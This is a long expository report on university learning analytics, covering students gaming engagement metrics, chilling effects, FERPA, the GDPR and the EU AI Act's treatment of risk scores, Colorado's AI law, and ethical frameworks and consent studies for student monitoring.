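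Log entries look the same whether or not a student reads the page, so researchers would have to look for indirect evidence that students open pages only to be counted. If page views rose after a university announced that it was counting them, but quiz marks did not change, students would probably be opening the extra pages without reading them.

Two of the alert trials give a little indirect evidence, most of it against the idea that many students fake engagement. The Staffordshire notifications did not lead students to log in more, although logging in is about the easiest way to look busy. The students may not have known that log-ins counted, however. At Indiana, the contacted students spent more time in Canvas and also got higher grades, which would not happen if they were only clicking.

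Many students who wanted to fake participation in Canvas would not know how. Canvas counts a student as participating when she submits an assignment, starts or submits a quiz, or posts in a discussion. In the survey by Dowell and Greenhalgh, 39 per cent thought that opening Canvas counted as participation, 39 per cent were unsure, and only 20 per cent correctly said that it did not. A student who opened Canvas every morning to look diligent would raise her page views and log-ins but not her participation figure.

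Monitoring data are more reliable now because students know little about how they are monitored, and informing them could make the data less reliable. Suppose that 100 students in a large course are going to fail and that 80 of them rarely log in, so a rule based on log-ins flags those 80. If 30 of them learn about the rule and start opening the course page each day without reading anything, the rule will flag only 50. Some of the 30 it misses may have welcomed a call from the university. A university that tells students what it measures therefore has a practical reason to choose measures that are hard to fake, such as missing assignments.

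### Whether records deter students from seeking help or protesting

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences of being seen doing it. It is hard to detect because it consists of things people don't do, such as asking a question or attending a meeting.

Some individual cases fit the description. Noah Rodriguez says he spends less time on campus at Melbourne, a student at Mt. San Antonio College dropped a course over its monitoring software, and one student who tried the dashboard by Ma and colleagues did not want instructors to see question counts. The dropped course is the strongest evidence because the student acted and lost time as a result. The dashboard comment only expresses a preference, and Rodriguez had also been through a misconduct case, so he may not be staying away out of fear of the Wi-Fi log.

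The effects of a punishment and of the record behind it are difficult to separate on a larger scale too. If fewer Melbourne students joined protests after the university disciplined 19 of them, the cause might be the location data, the reprimands, the new rules or a loss of interest in the issue. Counting protesters before and after would not show which. Researchers could learn more by telling some students that the university can trace their phones, telling a comparable group nothing, and asking both groups whether they would attend a lawful protest, though this would measure only intentions.

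Claims about chilling effects often go further than the evidence. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* asserts that research "consistently demonstrates" that heavy surveillance suppresses risk-taking and creativity, but cites no research to support this. Its survey of 20 professionals and students asked about assessment and AI detectors, not about how surveillance affects learning. The paper also describes a "disclosure trap", in which students hide their use of AI even where it is allowed because they expect lower marks if they admit it. This would be a plausible chilling effect on honesty, but it would come more from fear of the marker's opinion than from fear of any automatic record.

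Monitoring could also lead some students to get more help. Some, like the student at the University of East Anglia who favoured forced meetings, do not ask for help even when nobody is watching. A log that prompts a call may get them help they would never have sought. The same log might discourage a student who is hiding an illness from her department from seeking help. The average effect across both kinds of student could therefore be near zero even if monitoring affected both.

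### The missing test

No study appears to have directly tested whether learning analytics reduces students' autonomy. Cerratto Pargman and McGrath (2021), in *Mapping the Ethics of Learning Analytics in Higher Education*, searched five databases and found only 21 studies, published between 2014 and 2019, that had collected evidence on the ethics of learning analytics. Most were surveys of perceptions, and most respondents represented institutions rather than students. Cerratto Pargman and McGrath called for more work on what happens when universities intervene, and on intellectual freedom. Jones (2022), in *The Datafied Student*, cites a review of 252 papers on learning analytics, of which only 18 per cent dealt with ethics or privacy and 9 per cent presented evidence of better learning outcomes.

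The trials of alerts and advising randomised students properly, but they measured attendance, grades and enrolment, and a student can become better or worse at running her own life without any of these changing.

A university could directly test how students respond to monitoring by randomly choosing half the sections of a large course, letting lecturers and advisers see page views only in those sections, and telling every student which arrangement applied to her. Researchers could then count the questions students asked and the optional readings they opened, and give them questionnaires used in self-determination research. The most informative measurement would come the following term, after the monitoring had stopped, because Lepper and Greene found their effect only after the camera was gone. Students in different sections would talk to each other, and the university would probably have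 to keep some security logs for every section, so the groups would differ only in who could see page views and what students had been told.

That trial would measure the effect of monitoring that students know about. Most students in the Canvas survey did not know that the system recorded their clicks, and researchers cannot use a questionnaire to ask students how a record affects them without telling them that it exists.

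## What the law allows and forbids

A student who learns that her university has given her a risk score may want to see it, correct it or stop the university from calculating it. Whether she can depends mostly on where she studies. American federal law mainly controls who may see her records, while European law also controls whether the university may collect and analyse her data.

### FERPA and the right to see a record

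The main American law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, or FERPA. It applies to institutions that receive funds from Department of Education programmes, including federal student grants and loans, so it covers nearly every American university. Once a student is at university, the rights under FERPA belong to her, not her parents.

Under the FERPA regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), a university must let a student inspect her education records within 45 days of a request and must answer reasonable requests to explain them. If she thinks a record is inaccurate or misleading, she can ask the university to amend it, and she can have a hearing if it refuses. If she loses, she can add a statement that the university must keep with the record. The Department of Education reads this as a right to fix mistakes in recording. A student whose transcript shows an F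 in a course she passed can have it corrected, but she cannot use FERPA to argue that her essay deserved a better mark.

### Why staff and vendors do not need consent

FERPA generally requires a university to get a student's signed and dated consent before it discloses identifiable information from her records, according to EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure*, a reprint of the current rules. But the rules list exceptions, and learning analytics relies mostly on the one for "school officials" with a "legitimate educational interest" in the records. The university itself defines both terms in a notice it sends students every year. An adviser who opens a dashboard of risk scores will usually meet the definition.

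Vendors can also qualify as school officials. The U.S. Department of Education's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) changed the rules so that universities could give student records to contractors without consent. The department's guidance, *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?*, lists four conditions. The contractor must do work for which the university would otherwise use its own employees, and the university must directly control how the contractor uses and maintains the records. The contractor may use the information only for the purpose for which the university shared it, and must fit the definition of a school official in the university's annual notice.

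The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* defends sharing student data with vendors without separate consent by comparing a vendor to the company that runs a bank's website. Customers who check their balance online are in practice dealing with that company, and nobody expects them to sign a separate consent form. The comparison is fair, and a university that needed every student's consent before using Canvas could hardly run a course. But the comparison depends on universities controlling their vendors, and the forum accepts that it is fair to ask whether they do. Sanfilippo and colleagues found that universities did little of the checking of plug-ins themselves.

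The 2008 changes also aimed to stop staff from opening records in which they have no legitimate interest. A university that let every lecturer see every student's page views might break that rule. FERPA does not restrict what a university collects, and it does little to prevent function creep. If the annual notice counts discipline as an educational interest, the network team can give Wi-Fi records to the conduct office without asking the student. FERPA does not cover records that a campus police unit makes and keeps for law enforcement.

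### No opt-out and no lawsuit

FERPA lets students opt out only of the release of "directory information", such as their names, email addresses and majors. It gives them no right to opt out of monitoring or scoring inside the university. Wisconsin therefore did not violate FERPA by refusing to let students leave the LAVA pilot.

Students cannot sue for a breach of FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a former student who wanted to become a teacher sued after a university official told the state's certification office about an allegation of sexual misconduct against him. A jury awarded him damages that included $450,000 for the FERPA breach. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the award, holding that Congress wrote FERPA as a condition on federal funding and did not give individuals rights they could enforce in court.

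A student's remaining option is to complain to the Department of Education, normally within 180 days. The department can order a university to change its practices and, as a last resort, withdraw its funding. No university is publicly known to have lost its funding this way, and the penalty is so severe that the department seems unlikely to use it over one misused dashboard. Letting students sue would have drawbacks too, since a university afraid of lawsuits might keep useful information from advisers.

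### Whether a risk score is an education record

FERPA's regulations define education records as records that relate directly to a student and that the university, or someone acting for it, maintains. A score displayed beside a student's name clearly relates to her, and it is still an education record if the vendor stores it on the university's behalf. The exemption for notes that one person keeps as a private memory aid does not cover a score that several advisers can open.

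It is harder to decide whether a university "maintains" a student's score, as FERPA requires for the score to be an education record. In *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that marks pupils gave each other's work were not education records before the teacher collected them. It associated "maintains" with records kept in a central place, such as a filing cabinet or a permanent database. Washington State's score changed overnight, so a university might argue that such a score is a passing calculation and not a record it keeps. This argument is weak if the score sits in a database and advisers act on it, but it is stronger for earlier scores that the system has overwritten. FERPA does not generally require a university to keep old scores, or to create a record of them at a student's request.

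A student can probably see her current score, but that does little to explain how the model produced it. The model's weights come from thousands of other students and are not a record about her. She can ask for an explanation of the score, and the university might satisfy her request by saying that about six in ten students with that score return. She could have a wrongly recorded grade corrected if the model uses it. An objection that the model underestimates students like her would probably fail, because it disputes a judgement rather than a fact.

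At a public university, a request under state public-records law may be more useful to her than one under FERPA. Such requests revealed the correspondence about EAB's models in Massachusetts and the support levels in Florida. They produce documents about the system in general, though, and a vendor may still claim trade secrets.

### The room scan at Cleveland State

Besides FERPA, public universities must follow the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches. In 2022 a federal judge applied it to an online exam. Cleveland State University, in Ohio, sometimes asked students to show their surroundings on camera before a remote test, to check for notes. In February 2021 Aaron Ogletree had to scan his bedroom before a chemistry exam. He complied, but ABA Journal's *University that scanned student's room during remote test violated Fourth Amendment* reports that he had first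 objected because there were tax documents in the room.

Judge J. Philip Calabrese ruled for Ogletree in August 2022. Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university's use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* explains his reasoning. He found that the scan was a search because the university is a public body and Ogletree reasonably expected privacy in his bedroom. To decide whether the search was reasonable, he weighed the student's privacy, the nature of the search, the university's concern about cheating and how well the scan addressed it. Only the concern about cheating favoured the university.

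In December 2022 the court issued an amended opinion in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), with a permanent injunction that protected only Ogletree. The injunction barred the university from scanning his room without his express consent or a reasonable alternative, and the case went to a federal appeals court (Cassulo, 2023, *Ogletree v. Cleveland State Univ*). *The Constitution and Online Exams*, a law review article, reports that the decision was later vacated, or cancelled, for procedural reasons. The decision therefore binds nobody, although another judge could still find its reasoning persuasive.

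Even if the ruling were still precedent, it would apply to few of the records used to calculate a risk score. The Fourth Amendment does not bind private universities, and the judge relied heavily on the special protection of the home. A student who opens a reading on the university's website has a much weaker claim that she expected the university not to notice.

### State laws on automated decisions

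Several American states have general privacy laws that let people opt out of some automated profiling. Virginia's, in force since 2023, covers profiling for several kinds of decisions, including enrolment in education. But it exempts public and private colleges and universities, as well as data that FERPA regulates, so a student could not use it to opt out of her own university's risk score.

Colorado has gone further, with a law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), the new law covers technology that processes personal data to produce outputs, such as predictions and recommendations, that materially influence important decisions in education and other fields. Davis Wright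 Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, and the state's attorney general also has to finish the rules.

An organisation that uses such technology will have to tell people beforehand. After an adverse outcome, it must explain the decision and how the person can find out what data the system relied on. Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado’s Repeal and Replacement* (2026) adds that it must offer meaningful human review on request. These rights look useful to a student with a risk score, but much depends on what counts as an adverse outcome. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) defines it as a decision that materially reduces access to an opportunity or service, or that leads to materially worse terms, such as a higher price. A score that blocked a student from registering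 for a course could qualify, but one that only prompted an adviser to call the student would not.

### From a census to the GDPR

European law starts from a broader idea, shaped largely by a dispute over a West German census. In 1983 the country planned to question its whole population. The Census Act also allowed officials to compare the answers with local residents' registers and pass some of the data to other authorities. Citizens challenged the Act, and on 15 December the Federal Constitutional Court let the census go ahead with extra safeguards but struck down the rules allowing those comparisons and transfers.

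The court derived a right to informational self-determination from the constitution's protection of human dignity and the free development of personality. It reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them are less free to plan and decide for themselves. Someone who expects the authorities to record her presence at a meeting, and fears the consequences, may stay at home. The judges thought this would harm democracy as well as the individual, because democracy depends on citizens who can act and take part. Rubel and Jones later made a similar argument about universities. The court's example also resembles the case of the students who sat in Arts West at Melbourne.

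The judges also held that no data is trivial under automatic processing, because what a record reveals depends on how it can be used and combined with other data. A term of clicks linked to a student's grades and library visits reveals a good deal about her, even though a single click at 17:33 reveals almost nothing. The judgment requires the state to decide the purpose before collecting data, which reverses the "relevance view" that a university may collect anything that might prove useful.

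Parliament may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, through a clear and proportionate law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, also allows such restrictions. The GDPR does not use the German term, and it has other sources, including earlier national laws and a 1995 EU directive, but it shares the judgment's main principles. An organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data, must state its purpose, and may collect only what that purpose requires. Reusing records for an incompatible purpose needs a new justification, which is close to the test that the Victorian regulator applied to Melbourne's Wi-Fi records.

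### Why consent is a weak basis

Under the GDPR, consent counts only if it is freely given, specific and informed. According to the regulation's preamble, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially when people are dealing with a public authority. A student who must use the LMS to get her degree has no real choice. In the International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications' *Working Paper on E-Learning Platforms* (2017), which was mainly about schools, data-protection commissioners from several countries concluded that free consent "can hardly be guaranteed in an educational context", especially where the platform is compulsory.

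Consent is also inconvenient for the university, because a student may withdraw it at any time. It works best for optional services, such as an app that compares students' progress with their own plans, provided that those who refuse lose nothing else.

For the main system, public universities usually argue instead that the processing is necessary for a public-interest task the law has given them, such as teaching. A private university may rely on its "legitimate interests", weighed against the student's, but public authorities cannot use that basis for their official tasks. Records that reveal health, religion or ethnic origin need an additional justification, often explicit consent. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. A university that used a student's weekly visits near the prayer room to predict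 her grades would therefore be taking a serious legal risk.

Evidence from trials matters legally because the use of student data must be "necessary". A university that can help students just as well using grades and missed assignments will struggle to show that it needs their Wi-Fi locations for the same purpose. Indiana's experiment suggests that early LMS activity can be useful, but a court might still ask whether a less detailed measure would have been enough.

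When a university processes a student's data on the basis of a public task or legitimate interests rather than consent, Article 21 of the GDPR lets her object for reasons connected with her own situation. She might, for example, be hiding from a violent former partner and not want lecturers to see when she is online. If she objects, the university must stop unless it can show that its grounds are compelling and override her interests, or that it needs the data for a legal claim. This right goes further than anything in FERPA, but it is not a general right to opt out, and a student who dislikes being scored may not have sufficient grounds.

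### Automated decisions and the credit-score cases

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if a law authorises them, a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents. In the last two cases, the person may ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Many university systems appear to fall outside the article because an adviser considers the score before the university acts on it. A 2023 ruling on credit scores made this less certain.

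SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave her the score and an outline of its method but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in legal protection, because the lender did not know the details of the calculation and the agency would not have to reveal them.

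Having a person formally make the decision is therefore not enough to avoid Article 22. If advisers nearly always follow a dropout score, a court might treat the score as the decision. The comparison with lenders is limited because EAB typically works for the university instead of selling scores about strangers, so the university is answerable for the model in any case. Georgia State's advisers also often acted on facts that were not in any database, so they relied less on scores than lenders who refuse nearly everyone with a low one.

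In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. It did not have to hand over the algorithm, which she would probably not have understood. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

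An explanation of that kind could be more useful to a student than the formula. "Your score would have been 0.74 instead of 0.58 if you had passed calculus" shows her what the model relied on and lets her spot a mistake. It does not show that passing calculus would improve her chances, because the model's features are not causes. On trade secrets, the court held that a company must submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A university could not simply repeat a vendor's claim of secrecy, as happened in Massachusetts.

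Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025. The law now permits more automated decisions, provided people can still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or ways of typing, in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A webcam system that rates how bored students look would be illegal. In its 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the European Commission accepted software that tracks where exam candidates are looking, as long as it does not infer how they feel.

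Other uses are permitted but "high-risk", which brings duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. EdLaw's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text, which lists four uses in education:

- deciding on access or admission, or assigning people to institutions;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assessing the level of education a person will receive or be able to access;
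- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

Exam-monitoring software such as Proctorio's clearly belongs to the last group if it uses AI. A dropout score is harder to place.

A model that ranks students may not count as AI under EU law. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system suggest that some uses of logistic regression fall outside it because they amount to basic data processing. EAB's Milwaukee model combined logistic regressions, so a European supplier of something similar could try that argument. It would be harder to make for a gradient-boosting model. A court may not accept the distinction, since it would be odd for a student's protection to depend on which of two formulas was used when both give much the same ranking.

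If the score does come from an AI system, the next question is whether the Act lists its use as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat evaluation of learning outcomes as high-risk only where it contributes to a final grade or a similar decision about a student's path. They expressly exclude learning analytics platforms that track engagement and progress and give teachers insights. A score that helps an adviser choose whom to call, the most common use, would therefore probably not count as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the Act's wording about steering the learning process could support a stricter reading.

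The classification of a dropout score can change when staff use it to place students. Under the draft, the rule on admissions also covers systems that assign students to particular programmes or courses. A system that recommends to staff whether a student should take a beginner, intermediate or advanced class is high-risk, even if staff can override it. Using a low dropout score to send a student to remedial mathematics comes close to such a recommendation. The draft exempts a tool that suggests courses directly to a student based on the interests and career goals she enters. This exemption fits the proposals of Weydner-Volkmann and Bär, since the student receives the advice and can ignore it without anyone knowing.

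The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list from the high-risk duties, for example because they only do preparatory work, but never if they profile people. A dropout score is profiling, so a listed system that produces one cannot use this exemption. However, profiling alone does not put a system on the list.

The classification depends on what the supplier intends the system for, so function creep has legal consequences. A university that buys a tool for arranging support calls and then uses it to decide who may enter a programme can become responsible as though it were the supplier. The draft also classes automated decisions on scholarship eligibility as high-risk, so an AI system that gave needy students money could face heavier duties than one that quietly labelled them likely to leave. This contrast is awkward but makes sense legally, because a wrong refusal of money shuts a student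 out, though the label may matter too.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but on 8 July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation that moved the date for education uses to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use before then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Many public universities will probably count as public authorities, but this depends partly on national law.

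The same regulation lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. This could permit corrections like those Gándara and colleagues tried, which require data on race. Suppliers of high-risk systems will also have to check for bias.

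### One discouraged student, two legal systems

Suppose Mira, a second-year student, wants to major in physics. Her adviser's screen shows a 52 per cent chance that she will finish a physics degree and an 81 per cent chance that she will finish one in business. The adviser says business "might suit you better" and does not mention the figures. Mira later sees them over the adviser's shoulder. The table compares what she could demand at a public university in the United States and at one in Germany, leaving aside state laws and the AI Act.

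| What Mira wants | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| To be told how the university uses her data | A yearly notice of her FERPA rights, which need not mention the model | A statement of the purposes and legal basis |
| To see the scores | Yes, within 45 days, if the university keeps them | Yes, normally within a month |
| To learn how the model reached them | A reasonable explanation of the record | An account of how her data led to the result, if Article 22 applies |
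| To correct a wrong grade in the data | Yes | Yes |
| To stop the scoring | No right | She can object, and the university must show compelling grounds to continue |
| To have someone reconsider | Only under the university's own procedures | Yes, if Article 22 applies |
| To go to court | Not under FERPA | Yes, and she can claim compensation for damage |

In both countries she first has to know that the scores exist. German law helps more here, because the university must tell students what it uses their data for. But this statement may be one page among many, and the students in Dowell and Greenhalgh's survey did not learn from Canvas's public documentation what Canvas collects.

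The most valuable German rights depend on Article 22, and it is uncertain whether that article applies because the Court of Justice has not ruled on a dropout score. Mira could argue that the adviser had no other evidence about her physics, followed the screen as advisers there nearly always do, and changed the course of her career. The university would reply that nobody decided anything, since she remained free to choose physics. That reply is strong if the adviser only made a suggestion. It is much weaker if the physics department turns away students with low scores, because that would resemble the loan refusals in the SCHUFA case.

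If Article 22 did not apply, she could get a copy of her scores and the personal data behind them, object to further scoring, and complain to the data-protection authority. If the university had told students only that the model was for offering support, it would also have to justify using a model built to predict dropout to guide their choice of subject. This may be her best argument, because she would not have to prove that the adviser followed the score.

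In the United States, Mira has a stronger legal case if the model uses her race. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and students can sue over intentional discrimination. A claim is more likely to succeed against a model that gives a Black applicant a lower score because it uses race as an input, as some of EAB's did, than against one that reaches a similar result through ZIP codes and high schools. The university might answer that it used race to offer more help, but that is harder to argue when its adviser has just steered her out of physics.

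The newer laws would help Mira only in some circumstances. From January 2027, she could ask for an explanation and human review if she studied in Colorado, the state's law covered her university, and the advice counted as a decision that materially reduced her access to physics. In the EU, the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on high-risk systems, even when a human made the final choice, so the German university could no longer rely on the argument that the adviser had used her own judgement. Mira would still have to show that there was a decision and that a tool comparing majors for advisers belongs on the high-risk list.

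## Ethical frameworks and what they would change

The law gives universities wide discretion over how they monitor students, especially in the United States. Researchers and sector bodies have proposed ethical frameworks to guide them, most of which call for transparency and respect for students' choices. The frameworks differ on what students may refuse and what universities owe them, and these differences are easiest to see when the frameworks are applied to the same system.

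### An early-alert system

*Beyond Compliance* describes an invented case, in which a university introduces early alerts for first-year introductory courses. Each week, software combines data from the LMS, attendance records and the gradebook. It gives each student a risk score from 0 to 100, based on four indicators:

- no LMS log-in for seven days;
- two missing assignments;
- attendance below 75 per cent;
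- a current course average below 70 per cent.

A student who scores 60 or more appears on an adviser's dashboard, and the adviser is expected to message her within 48 hours.

The case does not specify how much each indicator counts. Suppose each adds 25 points, so that a student needs three of the four to reach the threshold of 60. Leila commutes for two hours, downloads the week's reading and works offline. She has not logged in for a week and her attendance is 70 per cent, but her average is 85. She scores 50, so nobody contacts her. If the university lowered the threshold to 40, she would appear on the dashboard although she is doing well. She would also appear at a threshold of 60 if log-ins counted for 40 points and the other indicators for 20 each.

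The indicators also overlap. A student who misses two of the first five assignments and gets 90 on the rest averages 54, so he meets two indicators because of the same missed assignments. One week without logging in would then put him on the list.

### What the principles and codes require

Slade and Prinsloo, in *Learning Analytics* (2013), proposed one of the earliest frameworks. Slade was then leading work at the Open University on a tool to track students and trigger help, so she was not an outside critic. Their six principles would require a university to:

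1. treat learning analytics as a moral practice, by asking whether an intervention is appropriate as well as whether it works;
2. treat students as agents, who consent to the use of their data and help to interpret them;
3. accept that students change, by giving data an agreed expiry date and letting students request deletion;
4. accept that success has many causes, and that the data are incomplete and easy to misread;
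5. tell students why it uses their data, who can see them and how it protects students' identities;
6. use the data it has, because it "cannot afford to not use" them.

Slade and Prinsloo also want a university to give students it has classed as high-risk extra opportunities to prove the prediction wrong. They discuss "Rawlsian blindness" (after the philosopher John Rawls), which means leaving demographic details and earlier education out of predictions from the start. The early-alert score would meet that condition, since all four indicators concern the current course. But they leave open whether it is ethical to ignore facts that predict failure.

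Hendrik Drachsler and Wolfgang Greller published the DELICATE checklist in 2016. Its eight headings, as Times Higher Education gives them, are determination, explanation, legitimation, involvement, consent, anonymisation, technical issues and external issues. A university using it would decide why it wants analytics, explain this to students, establish that it may use the data, involve the people affected and ask for consent. It would also anonymise data, secure its systems and check outside companies. Anonymisation suits research on past students better than it suits early alerts. Downes, who prefers analytics that learners run for themselves, thinks such a complex framework is "full of loopholes" and so gives individuals no real protection.

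Jisc's *Code of practice for learning analytics* dates from 2015, but its current text refers to the UK's version of the GDPR. Sclater (2016) reports in *Developing a Code of Practice for Learning Analytics* that Jisc saw ethical and legal objections as barriers that might deny students the benefits of analytics. The code therefore aims to help universities adopt analytics as well as to restrain them.

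The code is more specific than the six principles. A university following it would assign responsibility for collecting and analysing the data, intervening, and deciding how long to keep the data. It would consult student representatives, explain the indicators, have qualified staff validate the score, and review whether the adviser's messages worked. Lecturers could not use the score in marking, since Jisc wants analytics to support learning, not assess it.

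Jisc's code says students should "normally" be able to see the metrics and labels attached to them, but a university may withhold analytics that it thinks could harm a student's progress or wellbeing. It must still show her the data if she asks. Jisc also wants universities to make sure that students who know about the monitoring do not stop participating. This is a real risk. In a 2006 study cited by Slade and Prinsloo, students who knew they were under surveillance changed their writing style and the range of topics they discussed online. The code does not explain how a university would notice such a change.

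LEAGUE, the framework in *Beyond Compliance* (2026), stands for lawfulness, equity, agency, governance, utility and ethics by design. A review committee would collect evidence under each heading, such as a map of the data, a comparison of how the alerts affect different groups, a notice to students and an evaluation of results. For the early-alert system, the committee would ask who approved the score, who may change the threshold and whether students who share devices or study offline are flagged unfairly. *Beyond Compliance* calls for this review before any lowering of the threshold from 60 to 40, because the change could greatly increase the number of flagged students and the advisers' workload.

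The committee can then approve, revise, pilot or pause the system. Rejection is not listed, although an indefinite pause would have the same effect. The LEAGUE paper rates its framework as the only one of five instruments, including Jisc's code and the GDPR, that covers all six dimensions, but those dimensions are LEAGUE's own headings. The paper describes LEAGUE as a conceptual model that has not yet been validated. LEAGUE may be most useful because it produces documents that students could ask to see, such as an evaluation report, and not only a commitment to fairness.

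### Whether a student can refuse

Jones argues in *Learning analytics and higher education* (2019) that universities should let students control how data about them move between people and systems. He would build this control on the single log-in that already connects a student's records. A privacy dashboard would show the student each use of her data, who receives them and why, with a switch for each choice. Software would pass her choices in machine-readable form to the university's other systems, which would have to apply them. In the early-alert case, Leila could share her attendance and marks with her adviser but withhold her log-ins. If the indicators were weighted equally, she could then score at most 75, and would reach 60 only if she met all three remaining indicators.

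The technical model is the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, a web standard from the early 2000s. A browser compared each website's privacy policy with the user's settings and warned of a mismatch. P3P failed because it was voluntary. Major companies such as Google got around users' settings, and browser makers never fully supported it. A university has a better chance of making such a system work, because it can set rules for its own systems and write them into contracts with vendors. In Norway, a service called Connect already lets students consent when they start using an outside company's tool. If they later opt out, the company is told to delete their identifiable data. A university there may still make some tools compulsory.

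Jones would also let universities set defaults, steer students towards particular choices and override some of their preferences, provided they give reasons. He acknowledges that the model is untested. Its value would depend on how often universities overrode students' preferences.

Even with a good dashboard, consent has limits beyond the difficulty of refusing a compulsory LMS. In *A Data Protection Framework for Learning Analytics*, Cormack argues that consent given on joining a course provides no meaningful control three or more years later. Slade and Prinsloo propose renewing consent regularly to address this. Cormack and Sclater also warn that relying on consent may leave out the students most likely to benefit from early help. Consent also does little to establish which purposes are legitimate or which analyses are too risky. In *Student Vulnerability, Agency and Learning Analytics*,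 Prinsloo concludes that a simple choice to opt in or out cannot deal with the ways students are vulnerable.

The Open University consulted 50 students over three weeks before adopting its 2014 policy on the ethical use of student data. According to Prinsloo and Slade (2017), in *Ethics and Learning Analytics*, the students' major concern was whether they could actively consent or opt out. The policy nevertheless treats students as having consented when they reserve a place or register, and does not address those who would prefer to opt out.

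### Who answers when a university asks

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied how students respond when a university asks for consent. For *Disparities in Students' Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, they emailed 4,000 students at the University of Michigan, half men and half women, with as even a mix of ethnic groups as numbers allowed. Some emails invited students to opt in to the use of their data for learning analytics, and others invited them to opt out, though the choice was hypothetical. Only 272 students (6.8 per cent) clicked an answer, and 197 of them (72 per cent) agreed to the use of their data.

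Women answered more often than men, and White students more often than Black students. Among those who answered, the researchers found no significant difference between groups in the share who agreed. The last two columns of the table apply two default rules, opt-in and opt-out, to the researchers' counts. Under opt-in, the university uses data only from students who said yes, while under opt-out it uses data from everyone except students who said no.

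| Group | Emailed | Answered | Agreed | Data used with opt-in | Data missing with opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,108 | 98 (8.8%) | 71 | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 1,104 | 72 (6.5%) | 57 | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic | 1,104 | 74 (6.7%) | 52 | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 684 | 28 (4.1%) | 17 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| All | 4,000 | 272 (6.8%) | 197 | 4.9% | 1.9% |

The default affects who is included far more than students' opinions do. With opt-in, the university would have data on 5 per cent of students, and White students would be more than twice as likely as Black students to be included. With opt-out, it would have data on 98 per cent, and the share missing would differ between groups by about one percentage point.

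One of the researchers argued in Inside Higher Ed that rushing to provide opt-outs may hurt students, because when a student withholds her data, predictions become less accurate for students like her, including those who still share theirs. The reasoning is sound, but the Michigan figures make a much stronger case against opt-in than against opt-out. A real, well-publicised opt-out might attract more refusals than one email did, and from different students. Florian Schaub, another of the researchers, told the University of Michigan School of Information that the risk of biased models was no reason to deny students a choice, and that universities should adjust the models carefully.

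The wording of the email probably also affected whether people agreed to the use of their data. Of those who answered, 78 per cent agreed after the opt-in email and 67 per cent after the opt-out email. Li and colleagues report that this gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.39), but a standard test on their published counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the printed figure may be a mistake.

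In a follow-up survey that 119 students completed, those who trusted the university and were comfortable with lecturers using their data were more likely to agree, and those worried about data collection were less likely to. The opinion article says that Black students expressed less trust, but only ten of them completed the survey, and the difference could be due to chance.

The email did not explain who would use the data or how, and students' answers depend on those details. *A decade later*, a study presented in April 2026, showed 369 participants videos of three kinds of system. They liked the predictive system least and were generally unwilling to share personal data, especially for emotion detection and gaze tracking. *Data sharing in learning analytics* (2025) found that people's attitudes to sharing shifted when they discussed it in groups, and proposes including such discussion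 in the consent process. Therefore, a student who agrees to "learning analytics" in general has not necessarily agreed to a risk score.

### The duty to act

A university can also wrong a student by doing too little. If its dashboard shows that she has stopped attending and handing in work, it can't claim ignorance when she fails. Slade and Prinsloo note that several writers on analytics see an obligation to act on such knowledge, and under their sixth principle a university can't avoid that obligation by choosing not to look. According to Cerratto Pargman, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *New Vistas on Responsible Learning Analytics*, ethical frameworks cover this duty less than they cover procedures for managing data.

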